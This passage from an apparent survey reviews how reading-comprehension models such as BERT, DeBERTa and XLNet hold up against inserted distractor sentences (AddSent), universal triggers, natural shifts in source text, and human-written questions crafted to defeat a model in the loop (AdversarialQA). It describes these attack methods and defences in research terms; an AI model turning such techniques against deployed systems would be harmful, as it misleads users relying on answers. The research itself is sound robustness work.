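$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log g(x, y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 - g(x, \bar y)\big)\big]$$

where $x$ and $y$ come from the same example and $\bar y$ comes from a different one. The classifier can only succeed if the representations share information, so training it together with BERT tends to increase their mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. A local version pairs a word of the answer with the other answer words and five words on either side. A global version pairs a summary of the whole answer with the rest of the passage and the question.

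The combined objective added 3.5 points on AddSent without lowering the SQuAD score. The local version alone added 2.6 points and the global version 1.2. Yeh and Chen report the best of at least three runs for each model, so the exact gains are uncertain. It is also unclear why the objective should favour the correct answer, because a fake answer has surrounding text too. The experiment is still fairly clean, because the network, the pretraining and the SQuAD questions stay the same.

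#### Matching a question part by part

Chen and Durrett (2020), in *Robust Question Answering Through Sub-part Alignment*, required the model to match every part of the question to something in the passage. Software first divides both texts into verbs and the phrases attached to them, and connects phrases that refer to the same thing. BERT-base then scores how well each part of the question matches each part of the passage. The model searches for the set of matches with the highest total score,

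$$f(\mathbf{a}) = \sum_i S(q_i, c_{a_i})$$

where $q_i$ is a part of the question, $c_{a_i}$ is the part of the passage matched to it and $S$ is BERT's score for the pair. Neighbouring parts of the question must match parts of the passage that are close together in the network of connections. An ordinary BERT reader then extracts the answer from the sentence matched to the question word.

When a question asks for the date of Super Bowl 50, the model can choose a distractor about the "Champ Bowl" only by explicitly matching "Super Bowl 50" to "Champ Bowl". That pair scores low, which counts against the fake answer even if the other words match well.

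Chen and Durrett also report that F1 on altered passages alone rose from 39.2 to 47.1 on AddSent and from 52.6 to 60.1 on AddOneSent. In a separate comparison, limited to questions with a question word such as "who" or "when", BERT scored 39.2 on altered AddSent passages. Training it to match each part independently raised the score to 46.8, and choosing the matches jointly raised it to 50.5. About two thirds of the gain came from learning to match parts, and the rest came from choosing the matches jointly.

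The design lowered the SQuAD score by 3.1 points, but the model did better than BERT on three of four datasets from other sources, with the largest gain on textbook questions (from 25.3 to 38.4). Its score also fell less under "universal triggers", nonsense strings that steer a model towards a chosen answer. These tests are useful because the model wasn't trained on any of them and they don't contain AddSent's distractors.

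Chen and Durrett also tried forbidding matches between different names. The model then left about 40 percent of the adversarial questions unanswered, but its F1 on the rest was 71.4, compared with about 63 for the unrestricted model. This rule suits AddSent particularly well, because most of its distractors replace a name.

### BERT and DeBERTa without a defence

Unlike the earlier readers, BERT is a transformer, a network in which every word can draw directly on every other word at each layer. It was pretrained on about 3 billion words or parts of words. Without any defence, BERT-base scored 51.0 on AddSent in Yeh and Chen's test, almost the same as the 51.4 of the ensemble in *FusionNet* (2017), a recurrent system that compares the passage with the question at several levels. BERT-base appears to do much better in other papers. Chen and Durrett report 61.8, and Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023)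 report 65.7 in *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*.

Most of this spread disappears when we compare only passages with a distractor. Yeh and Chen's AddOneSent score of 63.4 implies about 57 on those passages, if 787 of the 1,000 questions received a distractor. Wu and colleagues' two scores both imply 57, if they averaged over every entry in the released files and BERT-base scores 88 on ordinary questions. Chen and Durrett report 52.6 on such passages directly. In all three papers, BERT-base therefore gets a little over half the available F1 when a random distractor is present.

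The next table compares other systems on the same scale. The values in the last column are calculated from published AddOneSent scores, except the one for sub-part alignment, which was published directly. The SQuAD score of 95 for DeBERTa-large, a later and larger transformer, is assumed, but changing it by one point would change its value in the last column by only about 1.3.

| System | Pretrained network | SQuAD | AddOneSent, altered passages only |
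|---|---|---|---|
| RaSoR | None | 76.2 | 42 |
| QANet | None | 83.8 | 48 |
| Mnemonic Reader | None | 78.5 | 50 |
| DCN+ with sentence selector | Translation encoder, as input | 79.2 | 53 |
| Reader with WordNet links | None | 84.9 | 69 |
| Reinforced Mnemonic Reader | ELMo, as input | 86.3 | 62 |
| BERT-base | Whole model | 88.5 | 57 |
| BERT-base with mutual-information objective | Whole model | 88.6 | 58 |
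| BERT-base with sub-part alignment | Whole model | 84.7 | 60 |
| BERT ensemble | Whole model | 91.5 | 65 |
| DeBERTa-large | Whole model | 95 | 82 |
| People | – | 92.6 | 88 |

On the adversarial tests, a specialised design could still compete with an early pretrained model. BERT-base beats most of the earlier readers but not the reinforced Mnemonic Reader or the reader with WordNet links, both of which have lower SQuAD scores than BERT-base. Yeh and Chen describe their result as the best on these tests, but they compare it with the original Mnemonic Reader's scores and leave out the WordNet reader.

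Without any defence, DeBERTa-large scores about 25 points higher than BERT-base on altered passages and 13 points higher than the best specialised design in the table. It is within about 6 points of the human score. None of the four specialised designs gained as much over its own baseline as DeBERTa-large gained over BERT-base.

### Pretrained models under natural shifts

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, tested whether pretrained models are also more robust to non-adversarial changes in the test data. They compared thirteen models on seven datasets, training each model on one kind of text and testing it on another. In the reading-comprehension test, for example, models trained on questions about CNN articles answered questions about Daily Mail articles.

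Pretrained transformers usually lost less performance than older models when the test data differed from the training data. On a sentence-similarity test, a recurrent model's score fell by more than 35 percent when the source of the captions changed, while RoBERTa's rose slightly. On a language-inference task, BERT scored 81.4 percent on the telephone conversations it was trained on, 82.3 percent on letters and 80.8 percent on face-to-face conversations. On film reviews, all the models had similar accuracy on the kind of review they were trained on, but the pretrained ones did best on the other kind.

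Model size had less effect. Larger versions of BERT and of ALBERT, a related model, lost at least as much accuracy as smaller ones when trained on one set of film reviews and tested on another. RoBERTa was more robust than the large version of BERT, and Hendrycks and colleagues point to its larger pretraining dataset as one of the main differences. RoBERTa's developers also trained it for longer and changed the training procedure, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

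The amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because GloVe's word vectors, which the older models used, were trained on about 840 billion words, almost 300 times as much text as BERT. GloVe learns only one fixed vector per word, so a model that uses it must learn how words combine from the task's training data. BERT also learns this during pretraining. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the pretraining objective and the diversity of the text may contribute, but they leave the cause open.

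None of their tests used distractors, which they consider less relevant to practical use. Their results show that pretrained models can be more robust in general, but a model that handles a new kind of film review well may still be misled by a distractor and confuse ABC with NBC.

### Separating architecture from pretraining

Moving from BiDAF to BERT changed the network, the amount of training text and the training objective all at once. Moving from BERT-base to DeBERTa-large also changed the network's size. Either step could therefore support the claim that architecture matters or that data does, though larger comparisons later found that architecture had little effect under natural distribution shifts.

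To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers would have to pretrain different networks of similar size on the same text with the same objective, fine-tune them on the same questions, and score them in the same way. To isolate the effect of the pretraining text, they would have to vary only the text and keep the network and objective fixed. Each model would need several runs, because some of the gains above are only a few points. The models' SQuAD scores would also differ, so effective robustness would be more informative than the adversarial score alone.

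Salant and Berant (2017), in *Contextualized Word Representations for Reading Comprehension*, came fairly close to this with a recurrent model. They added a layer to RaSoR that lets each word's representation depend on the surrounding words, and trained this layer on SQuAD alone. Then they also fed it the output of a language model, a network already trained to predict the next word in a large collection of text, which they kept fixed.

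| Model | SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaSoR | 78.7 | 39.5 | 49.5 |
| With context layer | 82.5 | 44.5 | 53.9 |
| With context layer and language model | 84.0 | 47.0 | 57.0 |

In this reader, the new layer, an architectural change that used no extra text, added 5.0 points on AddSent, and the pretrained language model added another 2.5. Both gains are close to what the trend across the 2017 systems and their successors predicts from the higher SQuAD scores (about 5.1 and 2.0 points). The changes made the reader better overall, but there is little sign that they made it especially resistant to distractors.

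Salant and Berant also checked whether the context layer helped only by making the network bigger. A layer of matching size that processed each word without its context reached 79.9 on SQuAD, compared with 82.5 for the context layer. They didn't report this check on AddSent. The language model adds both a large network and knowledge from text, and testing a copy with random weights would have helped separate their effects.

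The corresponding experiment for BERT would be to train the same network from random weights on SQuAD alone, which none of the experiments above did. That model would probably score far lower on SQuAD than the pretrained one, so a low AddSent score would mean little unless other models with similar SQuAD scores did better on AddSent.

Wu and colleagues better isolated the effect of the pretraining objective. They continued BERT-base's pretraining while slightly altering its input vectors to disturb its output as much as possible, and trained it to predict correctly anyway. On AdvGLUE, an adversarial benchmark of shorter language tasks, this raised the average score from 35.4 to 39.1. Continuing ordinary pretraining for the same number of steps reached only 36.4, so most of the gain came from the new objective. The same method raised BERT-base's AddSent score from 65.7 to 69.5, but that comparison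 had no matching run of ordinary pretraining, so some of the 3.8-point gain may come from the additional training.

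## More than a hundred leaderboard models on natural and adversarial test sets

Most of the experiments described so far compare too few models to show how closely adversarial scores follow SQuAD scores. In 2020, Miller and colleagues tested more than a hundred leaderboard models, exactly as their developers had submitted them. The models ranged from early systems such as Match-LSTM to the later pretrained transformers BERT and XLNet. The team used two adversarial test sets, AddSent and AddOneSent, and four new sets of ordinary questions.

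### Four new test sets

To measure the effect of the source text alone, the team repeated the procedure that had produced SQuAD on four kinds of text.

| Test set | Source | Documents | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia | The same list of 10,000 articles as SQuAD | 48 | 7,938 |
| New York Times | Articles from 2015 | 797 | 10,065 |
| Reddit | Posts from January 2016 | 1,969 | 9,803 |
| Amazon | Reviews of home and kitchen products | 1,909 | 9,885 |

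The new Wikipedia articles don't overlap with those in SQuAD's training or development set, and their text dates from around June 2016, when SQuAD came out. The team matched passage lengths to SQuAD's and gave crowdworkers the same instructions, interface, time per task, and inflation-adjusted pay. The two small differences were that the original hiring platform had closed and that each worker now wrote questions for at most five paragraphs instead of a whole article.

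Existing question-answering datasets usually differ in their text, question writers and instructions. Even human scores differ by 10 F1 points between SQuAD and NewsQA, a dataset of questions about news articles. In the new sets only the text changes, and the new Wikipedia set serves as a control. If repeating the procedure had made the questions harder, scores would fall on that set too.

### Overfitting to the leaderboard

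When a model's F1 falls from the old test set $S$ to a new one $S'$, the fall has three parts:

$$F_S - F_{S'} = \underbrace{(F_S - F_D)}_{\text{adaptivity gap}} + \underbrace{(F_D - F_{D'})}_{\text{distribution gap}} + \underbrace{(F_{D'} - F_{S'})}_{\text{generalization gap}}$$

Here $F_D$ is the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of questions like the old ones, and $F_{D'}$ is the equivalent score for the new ones. The adaptivity gap is positive if years of competition on one test set have produced models that suit its particular questions. The distribution gap is the effect of the new kind of question or text. The generalization gap comes from which new questions the team happened to collect, and is small, about ±0.6 F1 on the new Wikipedia set.

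Scores on the leaderboard test set and on new Wikipedia questions lie on a nearly perfect straight line (R² of 0.99) and differ by only 1.5 points on average. If teams had overfitted to the leaderboard, the later models should lose more on the new questions, and the trend should flatten at the top, but it stays straight.

The slope of that line is 0.92, though, so the gap grows slightly with the score. Models around 72 F1 lose nothing, while XLNet falls from 95.1 to 92.3. This pattern more likely comes from slightly noisier answers in the new set, which would lower the best readers' scores most, than from overfitting. Three of the paper's authors practised on 500 training questions and then answered about 1,000 from each set. They averaged 95.1 on SQuAD and 92.4 on new Wikipedia, a drop about as large as XLNet's, although they had not spent years competing on the leaderboard. Removing malformed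 questions and answers raised the models' scores on new Wikipedia by 0.86 on average.

The models lose 35 points on average on AddSent. On the new Wikipedia test set they lose only 1.5 points from all causes combined, so overfitting can't explain much of the adversarial gap.

### Newspapers, Reddit posts and product reviews

The table gives the results for all four sets, with straight lines fitted to the raw F1 scores unless the column says otherwise.

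| Test set | Models' mean drop | Human drop | Slope | R² | R² on probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The SQuAD score predicts all four scores well, even where the drop is large. A one-point gain on SQuAD corresponds to a gain of about 1.4 points on Amazon reviews. Liu and colleagues similarly found that 20 modelling approaches ranked much the same on human-written question-answering benchmarks, even when the passages and questions were very different.

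People lose about 3 points on Reddit and Amazon, so harder or more ambiguous questions can account for only a small part of the models' losses. Miller's team tested several other explanations, but the cause of the drop is still unknown. They took each model's SQuAD F1 for each type of answer, such as dates or names, and reweighted it by how common that type was in the new set. This predicts a loss of 2 to 3 points on Reddit, where the actual loss was 14.0. Differences in grammar between question and answer predict a loss of 1.9 points. The kinds of reasoning required predict almost none, although a hand count found that 20 percent of Reddit questions need world knowledge to connect their wording to the passage, compared with 8 percent in SQuAD.

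XLNet is the main exception to the trend. It has the highest SQuAD score but ranks 34th on New York Times articles, where it loses over 10 F1 points and about 40 exact-match points. A close variant, XLNet-123, loses only 2.2 F1 points. The team suspected that unusual characters in the text caused XLNet's drop, but normalising them didn't help.

### The same models under attack

AddSent and AddOneSent scores also rise with SQuAD scores, with slopes of 1.51 and 1.48 respectively, so the gap narrows as models improve. Progress on the leaderboard therefore came with better performance against distractors.

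The models scatter more around these lines, however, with an R² of 0.73 for AddSent and 0.79 for AddOneSent, lower than for any of the natural shifts. On the probit scale, R² for AddSent rises to 0.82, still below the 0.94 for Reddit and Amazon. AddOneSent resembles a natural shift in that it never queries the model, but its scatter is much closer to AddSent's. Choosing the worst distractor for each model therefore explains little of the scatter. Sampling error also explains little, because it is about 1.5 points per score, while the models scatter around the line by about 6.5 points.

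Miller's team learned that the developers of three models had trained them on SQuAD's development set, the source of AddSent's questions, so these models had already seen the correct answers. One of them, XLNet-123++, has the highest AddSent score, 77.2. XLNet-123 has the same SQuAD score but gets only 68.9 on AddSent. On Reddit questions, which neither model had seen, their scores differ by 0.1 points. Leaving out the three models hardly changes the overall correlation, but they shouldn't count as examples of robustness.

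### Why the sixteen early systems gave a weaker correlation

Among Jia and Liang's systems, R² was 0.43, or 0.17 without logistic regression. One reason it is so much higher here is the range of scores. The published tables list 93 models with AddSent scores, which is enough to calculate the correlation separately for models of similar strength. (The values for all 93, a slope of 1.45 and an R² of 0.72, differ slightly from the published ones.)

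| SQuAD F1 | Models | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71.0 to 79.9 | 18 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 80.1 to 86.0 | 34 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Both groups together, 71.0 to 86.0 | 52 | 0.9 | 0.39 |
| 86.7 to 89.8 | 16 | 3.7 | 0.31 |
| 90.6 to 95.1 | 23 | 3.2 | 0.61 |
| All, including two below 71 | 93 | 1.5 | 0.72 |

Within each of the first two groups, SQuAD scores barely predict AddSent scores. Pooling the two groups raises R² to 0.39 only because the combined scores span a wider range.

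But a narrow range is at most part of the explanation, because the models above 90 on SQuAD span less than 5 points and still have an R² of 0.61. Among them, each additional SQuAD point goes with about 3 more AddSent points, a trend steep enough to be clear despite the scatter. Most of these models build on BERT or XLNet. Better pretraining may raise both scores, whereas the changes that took earlier models from 80 to 86 on SQuAD seem to have done little to help them handle distractors. The six models between 80 and 81 average 42 on AddSent, and the eight between 85 and 86 average 43.

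Apart from logistic regression, Jia and Liang's systems had original scores that were close together and in the region where the trend is shallow, both of which lower R². With scores that close, a slope of 0.9 and the same scatter as the 52 weaker models here would give an R² of about 0.27. Chance could easily account for the difference between that and the 0.17 from 2017.

The narrow range weakens prediction much less under a natural shift. Of the 34 models with SQuAD scores between 80.1 and 86.0, 31 also have a Reddit score, and among these the SQuAD score predicts the Reddit score with an R² of 0.70. So a team choosing among similar models in 2018 could have relied on the leaderboard to predict performance on new kinds of text, but not on passages with distractors.

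### Robustness to distractors and to new text

Models that resist distractors unusually well are often not the ones that perform best on new text. The table pairs models with nearly equal SQuAD scores.

| Model | SQuAD | AddSent | New York Times | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smarnet | 80.2 | 50.9 | 74.9 | 59.0 |
| AVIQA | 80.5 | 39.3 | 78.1 | 67.7 |
| Reinforced Mnemonic Reader | 86.7 | 58.5 | 82.6 | 70.1 |
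| DNET ensemble | 86.7 | 49.8 | 83.5 | 75.0 |

Smarnet beats AVIQA by almost 12 points on AddSent but loses to it by almost 9 points on Reddit. The reinforced Mnemonic Reader shows the same pattern when compared with the DNET ensemble. XLNet is another example, since it ranks second on AddSent but has trouble with newspaper text.

These are striking pairs picked from a long list. Across the 31 models with both scores, the correlation between effective robustness on AddSent and on Reddit is −0.31, with a 95 percent interval from −0.60 to 0.06. This is weak evidence for a real trade-off, but better evidence against a single underlying robustness that would help a model on both tests. Describing a model as "more robust" is therefore incomplete without saying what it is more robust to.

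### A constant shift on the probit scale

The AddSent line has a slope of 0.99 on the probit scale, so every model on the line loses about the same number of probit units. That loss equals fewer points for the strongest models.

As an illustration, take the averages of the sixteen systems from 2017, which fell from 75.4 to 36.4. In probit units, this is a fall from 0.687 to −0.348, or about 1.03. Subtracting the same amount from other starting scores gives:

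| Original F1 | F1 after the same shift | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| 75.4 | 36.4 | 39 |
| 85 | 50 | 35 |
| 90 | 60 | 30 |
| 95 | 73 | 22 |

The 95 F1 model drops 17 points less than the average 2017 system, but its effective robustness on the probit scale is exactly the same. The drop should therefore shrink as models improve, even if nobody has found a way to make them resist distractors.

The illustration fits real models surprisingly well. The five later systems in Jia's thesis scored 5 to 16 points above the straight line through the sixteen original systems. The constant shift predicts all five scores to within 2.5 points, and each score is slightly below its prediction, so the later systems show no sign of extra robustness on this scale.

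The choice of scale matters a lot here. The probit line fits the 2020 data better than the raw line, which is a reason to prefer it, but it leaves 18 percent of the variation unexplained.

### Models trained on six datasets

Miller's team tested whether other training data could lift a model above the line that SQuAD-trained models follow. They used five entries from the 2019 shared task on Machine Reading for Question Answering (MRQA). In this competition, teams trained models on six question-answering datasets, including SQuAD, and the organisers tested them on twelve others.

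Delphi, the best of the five, scored higher on Reddit and Amazon than any model trained on SQuAD alone, and well above the trend lines. Many of the others showed little or no improvement. The table compares three of them with SQuAD-only models that have similar SQuAD scores.

| Model | Question-answering data | SQuAD | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Six datasets | 94.7 | 88.0 | 87.7 |
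| SpanBERT | SQuAD | 94.6 | 85.4 | 84.8 |
| BERT, whole-word version | Six datasets | 93.4 | 84.0 | 82.9 |
| BERT, tuned | SQuAD | 93.3 | 82.2 | 82.5 |
| BERT with adversarial training | Six datasets | 88.6 | 76.8 | 76.0 |
| MMIPN | SQuAD | 88.9 | 76.6 | 75.0 |

Against these partners, Delphi gains almost 3 points and the other two gain between 0.2 and 1.8. People score about 92 on both sets, so even Delphi remains more than 4 points behind them.

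The comparison can't isolate the effect of the data, because the models in each pair also differ in their pretrained networks and training methods. Miller and colleagues conclude only that extra data sometimes helps, and that nobody yet knows when. They didn't run these five models on AddSent. Training on more kinds of text might help with product reviews but not with distractors, just as Smarnet's resistance to distractors didn't help it on Reddit.

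### Why scores fall on a line

It isn't obvious why performance drops in such a regular pattern across a hundred models with different designs. Classical theory only limits the gap between a model's natural and adversarial scores, and any gap within that limit would be consistent with the theory.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller and colleagues offer a simple model in which a trend does appear. A classifier has to separate two classes, each a round cloud of points in a space with $d$ dimensions. The centres are at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and each cloud has spread $\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has accuracy $\Phi\big(\theta^\top\mu / (\lVert\theta\rVert\sigma)\big)$. A distribution shift multiplies $\mu$ by $\alpha$, multiplies the spread by $\gamma$, and moves the centres a distance $\beta$ in some direction $\Delta$. Substituting these changes into the formula gives

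$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

The first term is a line on the probit scale with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, the same for every classifier. The second term depends on how closely the direction of the shift aligns with the classifier's weights. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any weights learned independently of it, so the second term is close to zero and all the classifiers fall close to the line.

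An adversary who knows a classifier's weights can choose $\Delta$ to make the second term large. In the paper's simulation, which uses 100,000 dimensions, a random shift typically changes a classifier's accuracy by 0.05 probit units. A shift 3 percent as long, aimed at one classifier, lowers that classifier's accuracy by 0.47 probit units. Other classifiers lose accuracy to the extent that their weights resemble the target's.

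AddSent seems to fall between the two cases. Its distractors exploit word matching, a weakness that most of the models share. If the second term were equally negative for every model, the scores would still form a line on the probit scale. When $\alpha/\gamma$ is 1, that line would be parallel to the diagonal but well below it. AddSent produces roughly this pattern, and the extra scatter would come from models having the weakness to different degrees. This is an interpretation, because the theorem covers linear classifiers on artificial data and nobody has derived the behaviour of reading systems from it.

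The same paper describes two other ways to break the trend:

- **Training data that reveals the shift.** In the simulation, adding 50 or 100 examples from a distribution related to the shifted one raised scores under the shift and lowered the original scores. Training on distractors had a similar effect on BiDAF.
- **Features that are reliable only in the original data.** In another simulation, 10 of 500 features contain almost no noise, so relying on them gives a better original score. The shift adds equal noise to all 500, which makes the formerly clean features 26 times noisier and the others only 25 percent noisier.

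The second case is close to the shortcut explanation for SQuAD, with word overlap as the clean feature that a distractor spoils. It also has some support from real images. Adding ordinary random noise to small photographs gave an R² of 0.44, while adding noise with the same pattern of variation as the photographs gave 0.93.

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, start instead from the fact that models make similar mistakes. If a stronger model solves every example that a weaker one does and some others, each improvement adds a block of newly solved examples. A distribution shift changes how common each block is. If all the blocks change by similar proportions, the models' accuracies on the two test sets stay near a line.

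Accuracies are only sure to stay close to a line if the models are ordered and the shift is moderate. After a large enough shift, three perfectly ordered models with accuracies of 60, 70 and 80 percent could score 50, 90 and 90, which is far from a line. After a moderate shift, the size of the difference between the image dataset ImageNet and its 2019 replication, the middle model could be 16 points off the line if the models made mistakes independently, but at most 5.5 points off if they were ordered. Real ImageNet models are close to ordered, since the chance that a weaker model is right where a stronger one is wrong is always below 9 percent.

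This suggests that the scatter under AddSent also arises because distractors leave some questions as easy as before and make others nearly impossible for a model that matches words. Checking this would require each model's answers to individual questions, since average scores can't show whether two models get the same questions right.

### When the trend fails

Both theories allow for cases where the in-distribution score predicts badly, or even in the wrong direction. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found negative correlations between in-distribution and shifted scores on several real datasets. They point out that researchers who keep only the models with the best in-distribution scores will discard the most robust ones and never see the inverse pattern. A leaderboard also selects models this way, but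 the positive AddSent slope shows that selection didn't hide a general inverse trend there.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates how much a shortcut can widen the gap between training accuracy and accuracy under a distribution shift. A model can classify objects by shape, which is right about 85 percent of the time, or by colour, which agrees with the correct label in a share $p$ of the training examples but only $1-p$ of the shifted examples. As $p$ rises to 0.98, training accuracy approaches 99 percent and accuracy on the shifted examples falls to 14 percent. A model restricted to shape stays near 85 percent on both. The simulation is a worst case, because colour becomes more misleading at test time as it becomes more useful in training. A distractor in a reading-comprehension passage is less extreme, because it leaves the correct sentence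 in the passage, where word matching can still find it.

Shortcuts also interfere with more elaborate algorithms for estimating how well a model will perform on shifted data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) evaluates such algorithms and finds that they fail on datasets where an irrelevant attribute strongly predicts the label. The paper also divides PACS, an image dataset, by category, which involves no such shortcut. There, the rank correlation between predicted and actual performance averaged between 0.64 and 0.79. Strong shortcuts therefore seem to cause the failures more than differences between groups do.

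Two papers from 2026 find that accuracy can be a poor predictor of performance on a related task, recognising inputs unlike anything in the training data. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* reports that image classifiers with similar accuracy differ widely on this task. *One Model, Many Behaviors* compares 56 image models and finds a rank correlation with accuracy of 0.38 among the weaker ones and −0.08 among the stronger ones, a difference hidden by the overall correlation. Neither paper measures accuracy under a shift, so they offer only indirect evidence about distractors. The AddSent scores show the opposite pattern, with almost no correlation among models between 71 and 80 or between 80 and 86, and a fairly strong one above 90. In both cases, a single R² for the whole collection would mislead someone choosing between two particular models.

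## Questions written by people to defeat a model

AddSent keeps the question and changes the passage by fixed rules. People can attack a reading system more freely by writing new questions about an unaltered passage. *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known set of such questions, AdversarialQA, which uses passages from SQuAD.

### How people beat the model

A crowdworker reads a passage, writes a question and highlights the answer. A model trained on SQuAD then answers the question, and the program computes the F1 score between the two answers. If the score is above 40 percent, the worker has to try again. Otherwise the question goes into the dataset.

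The threshold lets the model win with an inexact answer. If the worker highlights "New York" and the model answers "New York City", F1 is 80 percent and the model wins. Workers also saw advice in the interface not to reuse words from the paragraph, which made word matching less useful from the start.

Bartolo and colleagues repeated the procedure with three models of increasing strength, collecting 10,000 training, 1,000 development and 1,000 test questions against each.

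| Model in the loop | SQuAD F1 | Attempts won by people | Questions judged answerable | Human F1 on the test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.5 | 59.4% | 88.0% | 78.5 |
| BERT-large | 90.3 | 47.1% | 85.4% | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 93.6 | 44.0% | 82.6% | 73.7 |

A worker can also "beat" a model with a bad question, so the researchers checked the work. Workers first had to pass a training exercise that the researchers graded by hand. After each batch, the researchers reviewed a sample of every worker's questions and discarded all questions from anyone whose success rate fell below 80 percent. For the development and test sets, three other people answered each question, and the researchers kept it only if at least one matched the original answer. The training questions didn't get this last check, so they probably contain more errors.

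The human F1 scores come from one randomly chosen checker per question. They are lower than the 86.8 that people scored on SQuAD, partly because AdversarialQA accepts only one answer per question. All three sets are scored the same way, though, so the scoring can't explain why human F1 falls from 78.5 to 73.7. Questions that beat a stronger model seem to be harder or more ambiguous for people too.

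Bartolo and colleagues read 100 questions each from SQuAD and the adversarial sets. They found that the passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57 percent of the SQuAD questions and 8 percent of those written to defeat BiDAF. The adversarial questions used more paraphrase, outside knowledge and inference across several statements. The longest run of words shared by a question and its passage averaged 3.0 words in SQuAD and 2.0 in the questions written to defeat RoBERTa.

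The share of attempts that people won is itself a useful measure of robustness, because people wrote new questions against each model. The three models rank in the same order as on SQuAD. But RoBERTa, which loses only 6.4 points on SQuAD, was still beaten in 44 percent of attempts. Some of the questions that beat it were unanswerable. If the test and development sets are representative, people beat the three models with an answerable question in about 52, 40 and 36 percent of attempts.

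### Why the model in the loop scores near zero

On the test questions collected against it, each original model has an exact match score of 0 and an F1 between 5 and 6. F1 is above zero because the threshold for counting an answer as wrong allows some overlap with the correct one. These scores don't measure the models' robustness, because the procedure removed every question they answered correctly. A model that people could beat only once in a thousand attempts would still score near zero on questions collected this way.

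Bartolo and colleagues tested how much of the effect was specific to one trained copy by retraining each model ten times on the same SQuAD data. They changed only the random starting weights and the order of the examples.

| Model | Original copy, F1 | Retrained copies, F1 | Retrained copies, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 5.5 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| BERT | 5.3 | 29.4 | 18.9 |
| RoBERTa | 5.9 | 26.7 | 16.1 |

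The retrained BERTs get almost a fifth of the questions exactly right, so the original model failed those because of chance differences in its training run. They still fail most of the questions, which suggests that most expose weaknesses shared by models with the same design and training data. Bartolo and colleagues suggest having people write questions against several models at once, so that the dataset depends less on any one trained model.

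### Training on the questions

The next table shows F1 for RoBERTa after training on different sets of questions. The first four rows each use 10,000 training questions about the same group of passages, so neither the amount of data nor the choice of passages explains the differences between them.

| Training questions | SQuAD | Against BiDAF | Against BERT | Against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
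| 10,000 from SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| 10,000 against BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| 10,000 against BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
| 10,000 against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |
| All of SQuAD | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
| All of SQuAD and all three adversarial sets | 86.9 | 74.1 | 65.1 | 52.7 |

When trained on questions written to defeat BiDAF, a much weaker model, RoBERTa scores 39.9 on the questions that had previously defeated it. Training on questions written to defeat RoBERTa itself raises the score only to 41.0. Adversarial training data therefore stays useful after better models arrive, even if the test questions written against the older model become too easy.

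Training only on adversarial questions lowers the SQuAD score, by 2.8 points for the BiDAF set and 10.7 for the RoBERTa set. The loss disappears when the training data also includes all of SQuAD. In the last two rows, the SQuAD scores differ by 0.6 points, but the scores on the questions written against RoBERTa differ by 26. Both rows use the same network and pretraining, so the extra questions alone produced a large gain in adversarial accuracy that the SQuAD score doesn't reflect.

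Training on adversarial questions helped BiDAF little. After training on 10,000 questions written against it, BiDAF scored 11.6 on the matching test set and 20.9 on SQuAD. After training on 10,000 SQuAD questions instead, it scored 15.7 and 54.3. Training on all of SQuAD and the three adversarial sets raised its score on the questions written against it to only 27.0.

This looks different from training on automatic distractors, which a BiDAF variant handled well. Answering people's questions takes more varied skills than ignoring an inserted sentence, which is a fairly uniform task. BERT and RoBERTa can learn some of those skills from 10,000 examples, but BiDAF apparently can't, either because of its architecture or because it wasn't pretrained.

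Bartolo and colleagues also tested RoBERTa on questions from other datasets. On DROP, where many questions compare things in the passage, it scored 39.4 F1 after training on SQuAD and 55.4 after training on the questions written against BiDAF. DROP's creators also used BiDAF as an opponent, so the shared method may explain part of the gain. On Natural Questions, whose creators used no opponent, RoBERTa scored 62.8 after training on SQuAD, 66.9 after training on the questions written against BiDAF, and 61.6 after training on those written against RoBERTa.

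### A randomized comparison with ordinary questions

These experiments compare adversarial questions with SQuAD questions, which different workers wrote several years earlier. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) made a cleaner comparison by randomly assigning workers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, and the third wrote ordinary questions with no model present. In total, 741 people wrote questions.

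All three groups saw the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, and workers earned $0.75 for writing five questions about a passage. In the adversarial groups, workers also earned $0.15 for each question on which the model's F1 was below 40 percent, so they could double their pay. The study therefore measures the effect of the whole adversarial procedure, including the bonus.

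Kaushik and colleagues then built three training sets of about 11,300 questions for the BERT comparison. For a passage where, say, two of the five questions had fooled BERT, they took:

- those two questions for the "fooled" set,
- two of the same group's five questions at random, whether or not they had fooled BERT, for the "random" set,
- two questions at random from the ordinary group for the "standard" set.

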